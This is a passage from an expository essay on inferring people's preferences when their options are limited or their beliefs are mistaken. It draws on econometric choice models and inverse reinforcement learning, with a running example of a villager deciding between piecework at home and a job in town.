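Freedman and colleagues also prove that errors about the option set can cancel out. Expected regret is zero if the person would pick the same thing from the true set and the assumed set, and if each pair of sets is equally likely to occur with the two swapped. Swapping them reverses the sign of the regret, so the harmful and helpful cases offset each other. Neither condition is plausible where people are deprived. A villager who favours town would pick something different if the job were open. The mistakes also probably run mostly in one direction, because an outsider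 can more easily credit a poor person with an option she lacks than overlook one she has.

### Whether to assume a large set

Deprivation belongs in class B, where the best option was out of the person's reach. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* advises erring towards assuming a large choice set, because this makes A2 more common and B3 rarer, but this is bad advice for the villager.

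Her real set is {H}, but the learner assumes {H, T}. If she favours home, this is an A2 error, and it happens to move the learner towards the truth. If she favours town, it is a B2 error. The learner can't tell which error it is making without knowing her taste, which is what it was trying to learn.

B2 is supposed to be fairly mild because the assumed set contains every option the person really had. If she had at least two, the set includes something worse than her choice, so the learner sees her reject a bad option and gets at least that much right. But the villager had only one option. If she favours town, piecework is the worst option in {H, T}, so the learner moves directly away from the truth, as in the worst cases of B3. It is also bound to be overconfident, since it should have stayed at even odds.

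Giving her a second real option may not help much. Suppose she could also sit idle, which is worth 0 to either kind of villager, and the learner now assumes {H, T, idle}. A day of piecework then multiplies the odds that she favours home by 7.2, compared with 7.4 before. She has turned down something worse, but both kinds of villager would have done so, so her rejecting it is hardly any evidence of which kind she is.

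The learner also cannot tell from the person's choices that its assumed set is too large, because someone who lacks an option never takes it, just like someone who dislikes it. By contrast, if the person takes an option outside the assumed set, that shows the set was wrong, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that the learner should then fall back on some safe behaviour. For someone with few options, it is better to consider several possible sets, as the learner in the last row of the first table does. Freedman and colleagues leave for future work a robot that spots implausible combinations of set and choice and checks them with the person.

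### When the system writes the menu

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that when a system learns from human feedback, the query fixes the choice set. If the system asks a person to compare two outputs, it knows which options she was given. But the choice set includes only the options the system offers. If a chatbot asks the villager to compare two plans for selling more piecework, her answer won't show whether she would prefer town.

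The person may also fail to take in all the relevant details of their options. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) separates the comparisons people actually give from a "deliberative reward", the evaluation they would make after processing all the relevant information. The standard method fits a reward to the comparisons as though they followed from that full evaluation. A rater who skims two long answers and misses a mistake in one of them has seen both options, but has in effect chosen as if the mistake weren't there.

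Most records of daily life don list the options a person had. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) points out that a comparison between two items enters such data only if both were available to the person, or if she came across or considered both. Treating the recorded comparisons as a fair sample confuses exposure with taste. In online shopping, search results, recommendations, promotions and stockouts all affect exposure, so people will rarely choose an item that a platform rarely shows them, however much they would have liked it.

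### What economists assume instead

Economists have worked on unobserved choice sets since the 1970s. Molinari (2020) explains the problem in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*. A person's choice may be her favourite of all the feasible options, or the only one she had or considered. Many cases lie in between, and the researcher doesn't know which one produced the data. Researchers can restrict the model, including how choice sets form, or collect better data. Molinari warns that they often pick restrictions to get a single answer rather than because the data support them.

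She treats options a person lacked and options the person didn't consider as one problem. That makes sense for the mathematics, since both gaps affect choices in the same way. Someone applying the tests still has to separate them, because somebody has to open the job to the villager if it was closed to her, but only has to tell her about it if she never noticed it.

Barseghyan and colleagues make one of the weakest useful assumptions about option sets, which is that everyone has at least some known number of options, two or more. Suppose there are five options and everyone has at least three. At worst a person is missing her two favourites, so whatever she picks must be among her top three. The share of people who pick an option therefore can't exceed the share who rank it in their top three. Many such inequalities together narrow people's preferences to a range, even if the options a person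 has depend on her tastes in some unknown way.

Barseghyan and colleagues applied this to 111,890 American households choosing the deductible on their car insurance, which is the part of a claim that the customer pays. The company offered five deductibles, from $100 to $1,000. Under the standard theory of choice under risk, almost no household should pick $200, because either $100 or $250 is better value. Yet 15.2 per cent picked it, more than picked $100 and $250 combined. They conclude that at least 76 per cent of households must have been choosing from a limited set. For instance, some sales agents may have quoted only a few of the deductibles. That figure depends on their model of preferences, though. A household that saw all five deductibles and took $200 because it looked like a sensible middle option would also be counted as having a limited set.

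The study also shows how much of a precise answer can come from assumptions. It expresses households' average caution as the extra amount they would pay to avoid a 10 per cent chance of losing $1,000:

- Assuming only that each household had at least three options, the amount is between $62 and $307.
- Assuming also that sets of a given size are all equally likely, it is between $115 and $117.
- Assuming instead that each deductible has its own chance of getting into the set, it is between $211 and $216.

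The last two ranges are narrow and don't overlap, although they come from the same households. (The data reject the equal-likelihood model on other grounds.)

For the villager, the method fails because of the minimum number of options it assumes. With two jobs, assuming a minimum of two means assuming that everyone had both, which is what we are trying to find out, and a minimum of one is compatible with any preferences. Barseghyan and colleagues allow a weaker version, in which each person's chance of having only one option stays below a known cap. Suppose 95 per cent of the village works at home on a given day, home is open to everyone, and nobody's chance of finding the town job closed is above 60 per cent, whatever her tastes. Then between 87.5 and 95 per cent would choose home if both jobs were open. If instead we know only that the employer turned away 60 per cent of the village, those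 people may all have wanted the job, and the lower bound falls to 35 per cent. The difference between 87.5 and 35 comes entirely from an assumption about whether people with a particular taste are more likely to lack the option.

### Learning the set from repeated choices

If nobody recorded the options, repeated choices may reveal them. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019) show how in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*. Their method requires at least three choices by each person from a set that stays the same. If many people buy a product but each buys it rarely, it is probably in many people's sets, but they usually choose something else. If only a few people buy it but they do so constantly, it is probably in few people's sets, and those who have the option choose it.

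In the village example, suppose that 20 per cent of villagers work in town on any given day, and that half of the people in town one day are there again the next. Then those who can get the job go about half the time, so they must be 40 per cent of the village for 20 per cent of it to be in town each day. The method counts the other 60 per cent, who never go, as not having the option.

The villager's problem comes back in that last step. The method assumes that every option in a person's set has some real chance of being picked, and that people with the same set and the same recorded characteristics draw their tastes afresh each time from the same distribution. A villager who could take the job but never would doesn't fit these assumptions, and the method groups her with the people whom the employer won't hire. In their estimates, Aguiar and Kashaev treat an option as outside the set if its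 estimated chance of being picked is below 1 per cent. So the method can distinguish an option that people sometimes take from one that they never take, but it can't tell whether they never take it because they strongly dislike it or because it isn't open to them.

Aguiar and Kashaev tested their method on breakfast cereal, using three consecutive purchases by each of 47,509 American households. They sorted cereals into five brands, counting store brands as one and all the smaller makers as another. About 70 per cent of households appeared to consider four or five brands, and about 16 per cent only one. They describe the one-brand households as extremely loyal customers who buy the same brand no matter what. The method treats this loyalty as a limit on the options a household considers rather than as a taste. The distinction may not matter much to a cereal maker, but a value learner needs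 it to tell a villager who loves home from one who can't leave.

Ignoring which brands each household considered distorted the estimates of preferences. A model that assumed every household considered all five brands gave a price coefficient of −16.11, where a more negative number means a stronger reaction to price. The coefficient was −5.84 among households that seemed to consider all five and −56.46 among those that considered all except Quaker. The assumption also changed which brand ranked first in the largest market. General Mills was the most popular overall, but Kellogg narrowly led among households that considered all five.

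The method also needs data from a lot of people. In one set of simulations with five options and five choice sets in use, it recovered all five sets in 29 per cent of trials with 2,000 people and in 93.5 per cent of trials with 50,000. It can't help a learner that has only one villager's record.

Its great advantage here is that it allows people with different option sets to have different tastes. Some other methods give that up for firmer answers. Barseghyan and Molinari (2023), in *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare*, use each household's choices in two kinds of car insurance. They allow for two types of decision-maker, but assume that within each type the options a household considers are unrelated to how cautious it is. For the villager, this would mean assuming that years without access to the town job did not affect how much she wants it. The assumption may be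 harmless for insurance, but here it rules out adaptation before the analysis starts.

Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle (2021), in *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, let consideration depend on taste in some versions of their model. Those versions require a variable, such as price, that shifts the appeal of the options and is unrelated to people's tastes. They also require that a single number capture how tastes differ, and that the ranking of any two options switch only once as that number rises. In the village, pay could serve as the price variable, provided that people haven't stopped wanting the work because of years of low pay.

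### Evidence from outside the choices

All these methods try to infer the options from the choices because the choice data don't list the options, though other records often do. Barseghyan and colleagues mention studies of college enrolment that lack data on where each student was admitted, and studies of hospital choice that lack data on which hospitals the doctor offered. Admission letters and referral notes would fill those gaps.

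For the villager, the equivalent is the employer's hiring roll, which would be more informative than any number of further days at home. The learner that gave even odds to the job having been open put the probability that she favours home at 0.56 after ten days at home. It should become almost certain that she does if the roll shows that the employer was hiring from her village all along, and return to 0.50 if the roll shows that the employer never hired there.

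Prices are easier to get but harder to use, because a price can affect a choice in two ways. Aguiar and Kashaev suggest that a higher price can reduce what people can afford, and advertising can make them aware of a product, without changing what they want. A bus fare the villager can't pay rules out the town job just as a refusal would, but a fare she can pay still makes the job less attractive. In the cereal study itself, price is part of the buyer's utility, and the calculation of how demand responds to price assumes that price doesn't affect which brands people consider. A learner has to decide which role a price plays, and people's choices alone may not be enough to tell.

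A refused application shows both that the option was closed and that the person wanted it enough to ask. The absence of refusals shows much less, because people who expect to be refused often don't apply. An employer who never hires from the village may therefore have no rejected applications from it.

Searches are evidence of what a person noticed. If the villager asked about the bus timetable, she had probably considered working in town. A lack of searching is ambiguous, because people look for what they want. In the insurance study by Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle, households that were indifferent to risk considered each of the safer policies 15 per cent less often than extremely cautious ones did. A villager who never looked for work in town may not want it, or she may have given up on it long ago.

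The remaining method is to ask her, and the useful questions at this stage are about her options rather than her wants: whether the employer hires people from her village, whether she has ever applied, and what other work she thought about last year. She can answer these accurately even if her preference has adapted. Suppose her answers about whether the job was open are right 80 per cent of the time. If she says after the ten days that it was open, the learner's probability that it was should rise from 0.12 to 0.36, and its probability that she favours home from 0.56 to 0.68. If she says it was closed, the probability that she favours home should instead fall to 0.52.

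The learner should also ask whether she *thought* the job was open, because a hiring roll can mislead it about this. If the employer started hiring from her village last spring and nobody told her, the roll would show that the job was open, but she would have kept choosing as if she had only one option.

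## Predicting choice from a larger set of options

A learner that knows which options a person had can try to predict what she would choose from a larger set. It describes each past option by its attributes, such as pay and distance, and fits a choice model to find the weight on each attribute that best explains her choices. It then describes the new option by the same attributes, calculates its utility from the weights, and applies the model to the larger set.

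Suppose the villager has been offered many kinds of home piecework at different rates, and has chosen among them often enough to show that a unit of pay is worth 0.5 to her. (As before, b is 1.) The town job pays 6 more than her usual work, so the extra pay is worth 3. The learner subtracts the cost of travel and uses the Boltzmann rule to calculate the probability that she would go.

### An attribute that never varied

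In this calculation, only the value of pay comes from her choices. None of her jobs has involved travel, so every weight on travel fits her record equally well, and the learner has to rely on its prior. Suppose that prior is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. She prefers town if the weight is above −3.

| Prior mean of the travel weight | Probability that she prefers town | Predicted probability that she goes on a given day |
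| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| −3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −5 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The last column is closer to one half because her choices are noisy. Another ten thousand days of piecework would not change anything in the table.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, prove a general version of this. When a researcher adds an option, the data identify the new choice probabilities only if the new option's payoff is a weighted combination of the existing payoffs, with weights that sum to one, plus an amount the researcher can state in advance. The weights must sum to one because a person's choices would look the same if every old option were worth 100 more to her. With weights that sum to one, the new option would also gain 100, and the forecast would stay the same. If the weights summed to 0.9, it would gain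 only 90, and the forecast would change even though the data hadn't.

A job halfway between two she has already done would meet this condition, but the town job doesn't because no mixture of home jobs includes travel. The learner can avoid this problem by setting in advance how much travel counts against a job, but that is the number most important to estimate.

Pay did vary, but perhaps not enough. Suppose her piecework has always paid between 6 and 8. The first learner assumed that utility rises linearly with pay, and a second assumes that it rises as 3.5 times the logarithm of pay. The utility difference between a job paying 6 and a job paying 8 is 1.00 under the linear assumption and 1.01 under the logarithmic one, so it would take more than a thousand years of daily choices to tell the two apart with any confidence. At the town wage of 13, though, the pay gain is worth 3.0 under the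 linear assumption and 2.2 under the logarithmic one. If travel lowers her utility by 2.5, the first learner predicts that she prefers town and the second that she prefers home.

Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, show that a standard model of choice under risk can extrapolate badly. In their example, two invented people, Anne and Bob, choose between a safe and a risky gamble in three pairs. Anne picks the safe gamble slightly more often in every pair (0.65 against Bob's 0.62 in one pair), and the fitted model estimates that she is more cautious. When the stakes are tripled, the same fitted model predicts that Bob will pick the safe gamble more often in every pair (0.74 against Anne's 0.69 in the same pair), though nothing in the data suggested a reversal. Sung and Wincelberg prove that the two most widely used utility functions for risk produce such reversals under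 a very broad class of assumptions about noise, so the problem comes from the shape of the utility function.

### Counting the same job more than once

The next assumption is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the Boltzmann rule, a villager who values home above town by 1 stays home with probability 0.73 when there is one town job. If a second employer on the same street offers an identical job, the probability falls to 0.58. With three identical jobs it falls to 0.48, so the rule predicts that she is more likely to leave than stay, even though the added jobs are no different from the first.

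Economists call this the red-bus/blue-bus problem. Suppose half the commuters in a city drive and half take a red bus, and then the bus company paints half its buses blue. The rule keeps the odds between driving and the red bus at one to one and gives the blue bus the same odds, so it predicts that only a third of commuters will drive. But repainting the buses gives drivers no reason to switch, so half should still drive.

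The rule behaves this way because it amounts to giving each option its own random boost every day and having the person take whichever comes out highest, so three jobs give three chances of a good draw. That is reasonable if the jobs differ in ways the learner can't see, such as the foreman's temper, but not if they are copies, because a bad day for one is then a bad day for all.

A *nested* model puts similar options in a group and lets their random boosts move together. With n identical town jobs in one group, the formula becomes:

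P(H) = exp(u(H)) / (exp(u(H)) + n^λ exp(u(T)))

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. When λ is 1, the boosts are independent and the model reduces to the Boltzmann rule, while near 0 the group counts as a single job.

| λ | One town job | Two | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Near 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The column for one town job has the same value in every row, so the learner can't estimate λ from the choices of someone who has only ever had one town job to consider. It needs records from people who faced different numbers of similar jobs, and somebody has to decide which jobs count as similar.

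A *mixed* model instead lets tastes differ between people. Suppose half the village favours home by 2 and half favours town by 2, so that half the village is at home on a typical day. If a second, identical town job is added, a Boltzmann rule fitted to the village as a whole predicts that the share at home will fall to 33 per cent. A mixed model predicts 43 per cent, because those who favour home mostly stay there however many town jobs there are. It still treats identical jobs as separate options for each person. For a single villager, the modeller can let her dislike of the road vary from day to day. This affects every town job alike, so their values rise and fall together, much as in a nested model. The modeller must then also estimate or assume how much her dislike varies.

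If her preference survives an option-set test whenever she would stay at home more than half the time, it will pass with two identical town jobs and fail with three. Elster's criterion avoids this problem because it concerns how she ranks home and town, not how often she picks each.

### Options that change how the others look

In all the models so far, adding an option can never make people choose an existing one more often. But people sometimes do choose an existing option more often when one that is plainly worse than it is added, which is called the *attraction effect*. For example, a second town job with the same pay and a longer walk might make the first more appealing.

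*Associative Networks in Decision Making* (Li, Tang and Zhang, 2026) presents a model that accounts for this and several other menu effects. In the model, a person first notices a random selection of the options in view. Each option she notices may bring others to mind, and when no more come to mind, she picks the best available option she has thought of. The options she thinks about can change, but her ranking of them stays the same.

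An option can bring others to mind even when nobody can choose it. A notice for a mill job that the villager could never get may remind her of a town job that she could get. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Soltani and colleagues in which decoys that people could not choose still reversed their choices. In another, by Chadd and colleagues, seeing unavailable options made people decide more slowly and sometimes worse, and participants were willing to pay to avoid seeing them.

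If the villager walks past the employer's gate every week, the town job may already have influenced her choices among kinds of piecework, even while it was closed to her. A learner that fits her weights as though the job didn't exist will mistake that influence for the effect of pay or some other attribute. Opening the town job might also have less effect than adding a job she had never heard of, since she has been thinking about the town job for years.

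### A forecast that holds tastes fixed

These models keep utilities fixed when the job opens, as choice models usually do. They can predict that the villager would switch to town, but they can't show that her ranking had adapted, because with fixed utilities, a switch can only mean that she preferred town all along. Baber argues for that explanation in many real cases, but here the modeller has assumed it.

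To detect an adapted ranking from choices, a learner needs choices made under at least two feasible sets, between options that belong to both. It can't use the choice between home and town, since town was missing from the first set, but it can use the choice between two kinds of work at home. Suppose that while the town job is closed, she spends 60 per cent of her days running a roadside stall and 40 per cent weaving indoors. If her utilities are fixed and the independence of irrelevant alternatives holds, the odds between the stall and weaving should stay at three to two when the job opens. If weaving overtakes the stall, she may have changed how she ranks them, as Elster's labourer did with his ways of farming.

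But similarity between options can produce the same pattern. The stall and the town job both offer company, so a villager who wants company that day might be equally happy with either. If she moves half of her stall days to the town job and weaves as often as before, she will spend 30 per cent of her days at the stall and 40 per cent weaving, so weaving will have overtaken the stall even though no utility has changed.

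Days when the town is shut for a holiday would help separate the two explanations. If the stall again gets 60 per cent of those days, the town job had only been taking days that would otherwise have gone to the stall. If weaving stays ahead, her ranking has probably changed, though not necessarily because of adaptation.

### Forecasts that don't require knowing utility

A job can also affect later days. Economists account for this with *dynamic discrete choice models*, in which a person considers both an option's payoff today and the situation, or *state*, it will leave her in tomorrow. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) treats these models and inverse reinforcement learning together, since both are used to infer payoffs from the behaviour of someone who looks ahead.

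Payoffs are harder to recover when people consider the future in their choices. With A actions and X states, there are AX payoffs but only (A − 1)X independent choice probabilities, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves X payoffs free, even if the learner knows how the choices are distributed and how much the person discounts the future.

Take a neighbour whom the town employer did hire. She goes to town on 73 per cent of days, whatever she did the day before. At least two accounts fit her perfectly:

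- *She enjoys the work.* A day in town is worth 1 more to her than a day at home, and has no after-effects.
- *She enjoys the day after.* A day in town is worth 0.8 less than a day at home, but the news and company she brings back make the next day better by 2, wherever she spends it. She counts tomorrow at 90 per cent of today, so this adds 1.8 and town is again ahead by 1.

Whether the learner needs to know which account is true depends on what it wants to forecast.

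| Change | P(town) if she enjoys the work | P(town) if she enjoys the day after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bus gets cheaper, which is worth 0.5 a trip | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| She moves to a shift that is the same on the day but where she meets nobody, so there is no after-effect | 0.73 | 0.31 |

Researchers usually choose between such accounts by *normalising*, which means setting the payoffs of one action to zero in every state. Doing this for staying at home excludes the second account without any evidence against it, because that account makes a day at home worth more after a day in town. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, point out that choice data can't refute this normalisation without further restrictions, but that it may still change the model's predictions.

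Norets and Tang (2014), in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, prove when normalising affects forecasts. Normalising is harmless if the change adds known amounts to payoffs or multiplies them all by the same known number, as with the cheaper bus. It generally gives wrong forecasts if the change affects how today's action leads to tomorrow's state, as with the lonely shift.

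Kalouptsidi and colleagues extend the results to nearly every sort of change that economists study:

| Change | Do the choices identify the forecast? |
| --- | --- |
| Add a stated amount to a payoff | Yes |
| Remove an option, with everything about the others unchanged | Yes |
| Add an option | Only if its payoff combines existing ones as described above, and its effects on later states combine theirs in a matching way |
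| Change the payoffs of different actions by different percentages | No |
| Change how actions lead to later states | Generally not |

Economists can forecast people's choices much more easily when a job closes than when one opens, but the option-set test requires forecasting choices after an opening. The result for closures also assumes that the payoffs of the remaining options stay the same, so it doesn't cover a person who comes to like those options more.

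The normalisation can have large effects. Kalouptsidi and colleagues study how American farmers switch land in and out of crops, using Scott's earlier model, which set some of the switching costs to zero. They use farmland resale prices to estimate those costs and reject the hypothesis that they are zero. Both versions of the model predict the same long-run response of land use to crop returns, but they predict opposite responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax would cause.

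An assumption with some justification can partly replace an arbitrary zero. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, show that restrictions from economic theory, such as that a payoff never falls as the market becomes more profitable, can help identify both payoffs and how much people discount the future. Most studies assume that people value next period at between 90 and 99 per cent of this one, and the 90 per cent in the neighbour's case was such an assumption. For one group of Iowa cornfields, the profitability restriction alone put the figure between 68 and 85 per cent. For the villager, a learner could reasonably assume that travel is never a pleasure, but it could then conclude only that town is ahead by at most 3.

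The assumed distribution of random boosts also matters, though not always for the forecast. Norets and Tang drop that assumption in a well-known model of when a bus company replaces its engines. The data are then consistent with payoff parameters five times as large as those used to generate the choices, but the forecasts barely change for most levels of mileage. In the simulations in Norets and Shimizu (2023), *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, however, the dynamic version of the Boltzmann rule could mislead when the boosts had a different distribution from the one it assumes, especially about counterfactuals.

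When the observed choices don't determine a single forecast, a learner can still report a range. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (2026) develops statistical methods for such ranges without restricting the distribution of preferences. Suppose the villager weaves on 40 per cent of days and runs the stall on the rest, and we assume only that she has some ranking each day and that opening the town job doesn't alter it. After the job opens, she will weave on 0 to 40 per cent of days and work in town on 0 to 100 per cent. Even the 40 per cent limit fails if there is an attraction effect. Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, take a similar approach. When the data narrow the parameters only to a set, they use the whole set to make predictions.

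Even if we predicted her choice correctly, we still wouldn't know how much better off she would be. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that identifying the change in behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for identifying the change in welfare. Similarly, *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) finds that in models of consumer demand, the normalisation doesn't affect market shares but generally does affect levels of welfare.

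A forecast of one villager's choice may also fail when the job opens to the whole village. If she would mind the journey less with company, her choice may depend on who else goes. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that when people's payoffs depend on one another's actions, even adding a stated amount to a payoff can have effects that the data don't identify, because each person's response changes the situation for the others.

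### Carrying a reward into new circumstances

The same difficulty arises in inverse reinforcement learning with *reward transfer*, the use of a reward function inferred in one environment to predict or plan in another. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) give the example of engineers who observe drivers on a test track to build a system that will drive on city streets. Imitating the drivers isn't enough, because the streets call for actions that nobody took on the track. The engineers hope that the drivers' reward is the same in both places.

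When a system first estimates the reward and then plans with it, errors in the estimate carry over into the plan. Hao and colleagues solve for both at once, which removes the leading part of that error, and they confirm the advantage in a simulator of sepsis treatment. But their system, like the two-step method, must use a normalisation to fix the level of the reward in each state. Both methods converge on the same answer as the data grow, and that answer will generally be wrong if the normalisation is wrong and the new environment changes how actions lead to later states.

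Measured rewards could replace the arbitrary level. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* suggests using observed rewards where some exist. For the villager, these might be her own ratings of her days at home, but those ratings may have adapted along with her preferences.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) separates the parts of a reward that demonstrations in a given environment can reveal from the parts that no number of demonstrations there can reveal. The hidden parts include trade-offs between today and tomorrow that cancel out, like the neighbour's pleasant day after, and rewards in states that the person can't reach. While the job is closed, the villager can't work in town, so demonstrations can't reveal the villager's reward for doing so.

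Demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity. Villin and colleagues have the learner choose which environment to watch next, based on where it has the most left to learn. Their method needs up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives they compare it with. Their guarantee also covers environments the learner couldn't choose, but with an error that more demonstrations don't remove. A later section discusses the separate problem of arranging new situations for a real person.

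The method assumes that the reward is the same in every environment. Economists make the same assumption when they combine data from different groups of people. Norets and Tang show that data from two groups whose actions lead to later states in different ways can together identify payoffs that neither group's data identify alone. They suggest using workers with private and public pensions, provided that both groups value income and leisure in the same way. For the villager, the second group would be people in a village where the employer has always hired, but assuming that they share her reward would again rule out adaptation from the start.

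A learner that pooled data from the two villages would estimate the cost of travel entirely from the other village, because nobody in the villager's own village has made the journey. In the earlier example, the cost is 1 for someone who has always had access to the job and 5 for the villager now. The learner would predict that she stays at home with probability 0.12 on the first morning the job is open, but the true probability is 0.88. It would answer the always-open question correctly but not the opened-today question, and no choice in either village would reveal the mistake until the employer started hiring.

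## Correcting false beliefs and predicting the informed choice

Suppose the town employer would hire the villager any day she asked, and she knows it, but she stays at home because she thinks the job pays 8 when it really pays 13. The option-set test can't help here, since the job is already open. The information test asks what she would choose if someone corrected her mistake. A learner can estimate the answer in four steps:

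1. Model what she believed when she chose.
2. Infer her utilities from her choices, given those beliefs.
3. Replace her beliefs with accurate ones and keep the utilities.
4. Recompute her choice.

### What one refusal shows

Let c be the cost of travel in units of pay. Each unit is worth 0.5 utility to her, so c is 10 for the villager who really favours home and 2 for the one who really favours town. Ignoring noise for now, we assume she always takes the option she thinks is better. Home pays 7, and she thinks the town job is worth 8 − c after travel. She stays at home, so 8 − c must be less than 7, which means c is more than 1.

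A learner that assumes she knew the true pay instead infers that 13 − c is less than 7, so c is more than 6. It then recomputes her choice with the true pay and reports that her informed preference is to stay at home. This result was guaranteed because the learner treated her choice as informed from the start.

In fact she would choose town if c is below 6 and home if c is above 6. Her refusal shows only that c is above 1, so either choice is still possible. The table gives the probability that her informed choice is home, for learners that start by treating every value of c in some range as equally likely.

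| Range of c | Before seeing her refuse | After, modelling her belief | After, assuming she knew the pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 12 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 0 to 20 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 1 |

Seeing her refuse moves the correct answer by 0.05 at most, while widening the range moves it by 0.19.

Choices she made under other beliefs would help more, even if those beliefs were also false. If she believed a rumour last year that the job paid 12 and still stayed at home, c must be more than 5. If she once set out for town because she had heard it paid 10, c must be less than 3.

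Repetition also seems to help under the Boltzmann rule. With b = 1 and only two kinds of villager, ten days at home multiply the odds that she favours home by about 100, even when the learner knows she thinks the job pays 8. This is because a villager who favoured town would still go there on 38 per cent of days with that belief, and she would learn the true pay on her first trip. But if she made up her mind once and has followed a routine ever since, the ten days contain only one decision, and the odds should rise by a factor of 1.6.

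### Inferring beliefs and wants together

Usually nobody has recorded what the person believed, so the learner has to infer both her beliefs and her utilities from the same behaviour. Suppose it starts with even odds that the villager favours home or town and, independently, even odds that she thinks the job pays 13 or 8. After it sees her stay home for one day, the probability that she favours home is 0.72, and the probability that she has the pay wrong is 0.62. These conclusions depend on each other. If she favours town, the probability that she has the pay wrong is 0.84, since that would explain why she stayed. The probability that she favours home rises to 0.88 if the learner finds out that she knew the pay, and falls to 0.61 if it finds out that she thought the job paid 8.

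Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, give the example of Harold, who crosses campus on a Sunday and finds the library locked. He may have wanted a book and thought the library was open. Or he may have been almost sure it was closed, but needed the book so badly that a slim chance was worth the walk. (A later section gives the proof that beliefs and utilities can trade off in this way.)

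Some behaviour narrows down a person's beliefs and desires at once. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment, developed from the earlier paper, in which a student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks visit the campus (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican), but there are only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and round a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

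Their model reaches the same conclusion by running a planner in reverse. For each combination of wants and starting beliefs, it computes what the student would see from each position, how that would change his beliefs, and how likely each step would then be under the Boltzmann rule, with a small penalty for every step. It then uses Bayes' rule to find the combinations that best explain his path. A student who liked Korean food best would probably have stopped at the first truck, and one who liked Lebanese food best would have stayed at the second.

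Sixteen participants judged 73 such scenes. The model's estimates correlated with their average judgements at 0.91 for wants and 0.78 for beliefs. For a version of the model that assumed the student already knew where the trucks were, the correlations were only 0.72 for wants and about zero for beliefs. The learner that assumes the villager knows the pay makes the same mistake.

The student is an animated triangle, so these figures measure agreement with human observers, not accuracy about anyone's real wants. The model also holds the student's wants fixed during each scene, so it can't represent a student who finds no Mexican truck and decides, like the fox, that Mexican food isn't very good anyway.

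The villager could make a similar detour if the employer posted the wage at a crossroads outside the village. If she walks there, reads that the job pays 13, and turns back, she was hoping for more than 13, and c must be above 6. If she never walks there, she may dislike travel or be sure that the pay is low.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* models temptation as well as false beliefs. Its simulated person walks around a grid containing a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two donut shops, and is impatient in an inconsistent way. Such a person would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On one path, the walker heads for the cafe but ends up in a donut shop on the way. On another, the walker takes a long route to the cafe, perhaps to avoid the donuts. If the noodle shop is closed, the walker may instead have gone that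 way for noodles, without knowing it was closed, and settled for the cafe. The model assigns a probability to each explanation.

The researchers compared the model with human judges in three experiments:

- They told 120 people that the walker was well informed. These judges gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation on the first path and avoided it on the second.
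- They told another group nothing about what the walker knew. Thirty-one people explained the first path and 40 the second. False beliefs and plain preferences now did better than temptation, both with the judges and in the model.
- They showed 50 people a walker who chose donuts twice and the cafe once. Of these, 54 per cent said the walker preferred the cafe, and the model gave this a probability of 0.59. The margin of error on the 54 per cent was 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly split.

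Temptation complicates the last step of the information test. A walker who can't resist donuts will eat them however well informed he is, so recomputing his choice with true beliefs still predicts that he will eat them. Whoever runs the test has to decide whether to remove the temptation too, which goes beyond correcting beliefs.

These early models work on small grids, and the modeller must list the possible beliefs in advance. Later researchers have made such inferences faster and extended them to language. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, infer a person's goal from a single snapshot, using about 10 sampled paths per goal where an earlier method needed over 300,000. They don't model false beliefs. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, use a language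 model to translate sentences about a player's beliefs into statements about probability. They then check these statements against the beliefs that best explain how the player searches boxes for keys. From people's ratings of such sentences, they estimate that "believes" implies a probability of at least 0.75 and "might" at least 0.20.

A learner could use figures like these to interpret what the villager says. Suppose she thinks the job pays either 8 or 13. If she says it might pay 13, she expects at least 9 on average, and by staying at home she shows that c is above 2. If she says she believes it pays 13, she expects at least 11.75, and c must be above 4.75. (The thresholds come from one puzzle game, so a learner would want to check them with her.)

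### Evaluators who see part of what happened

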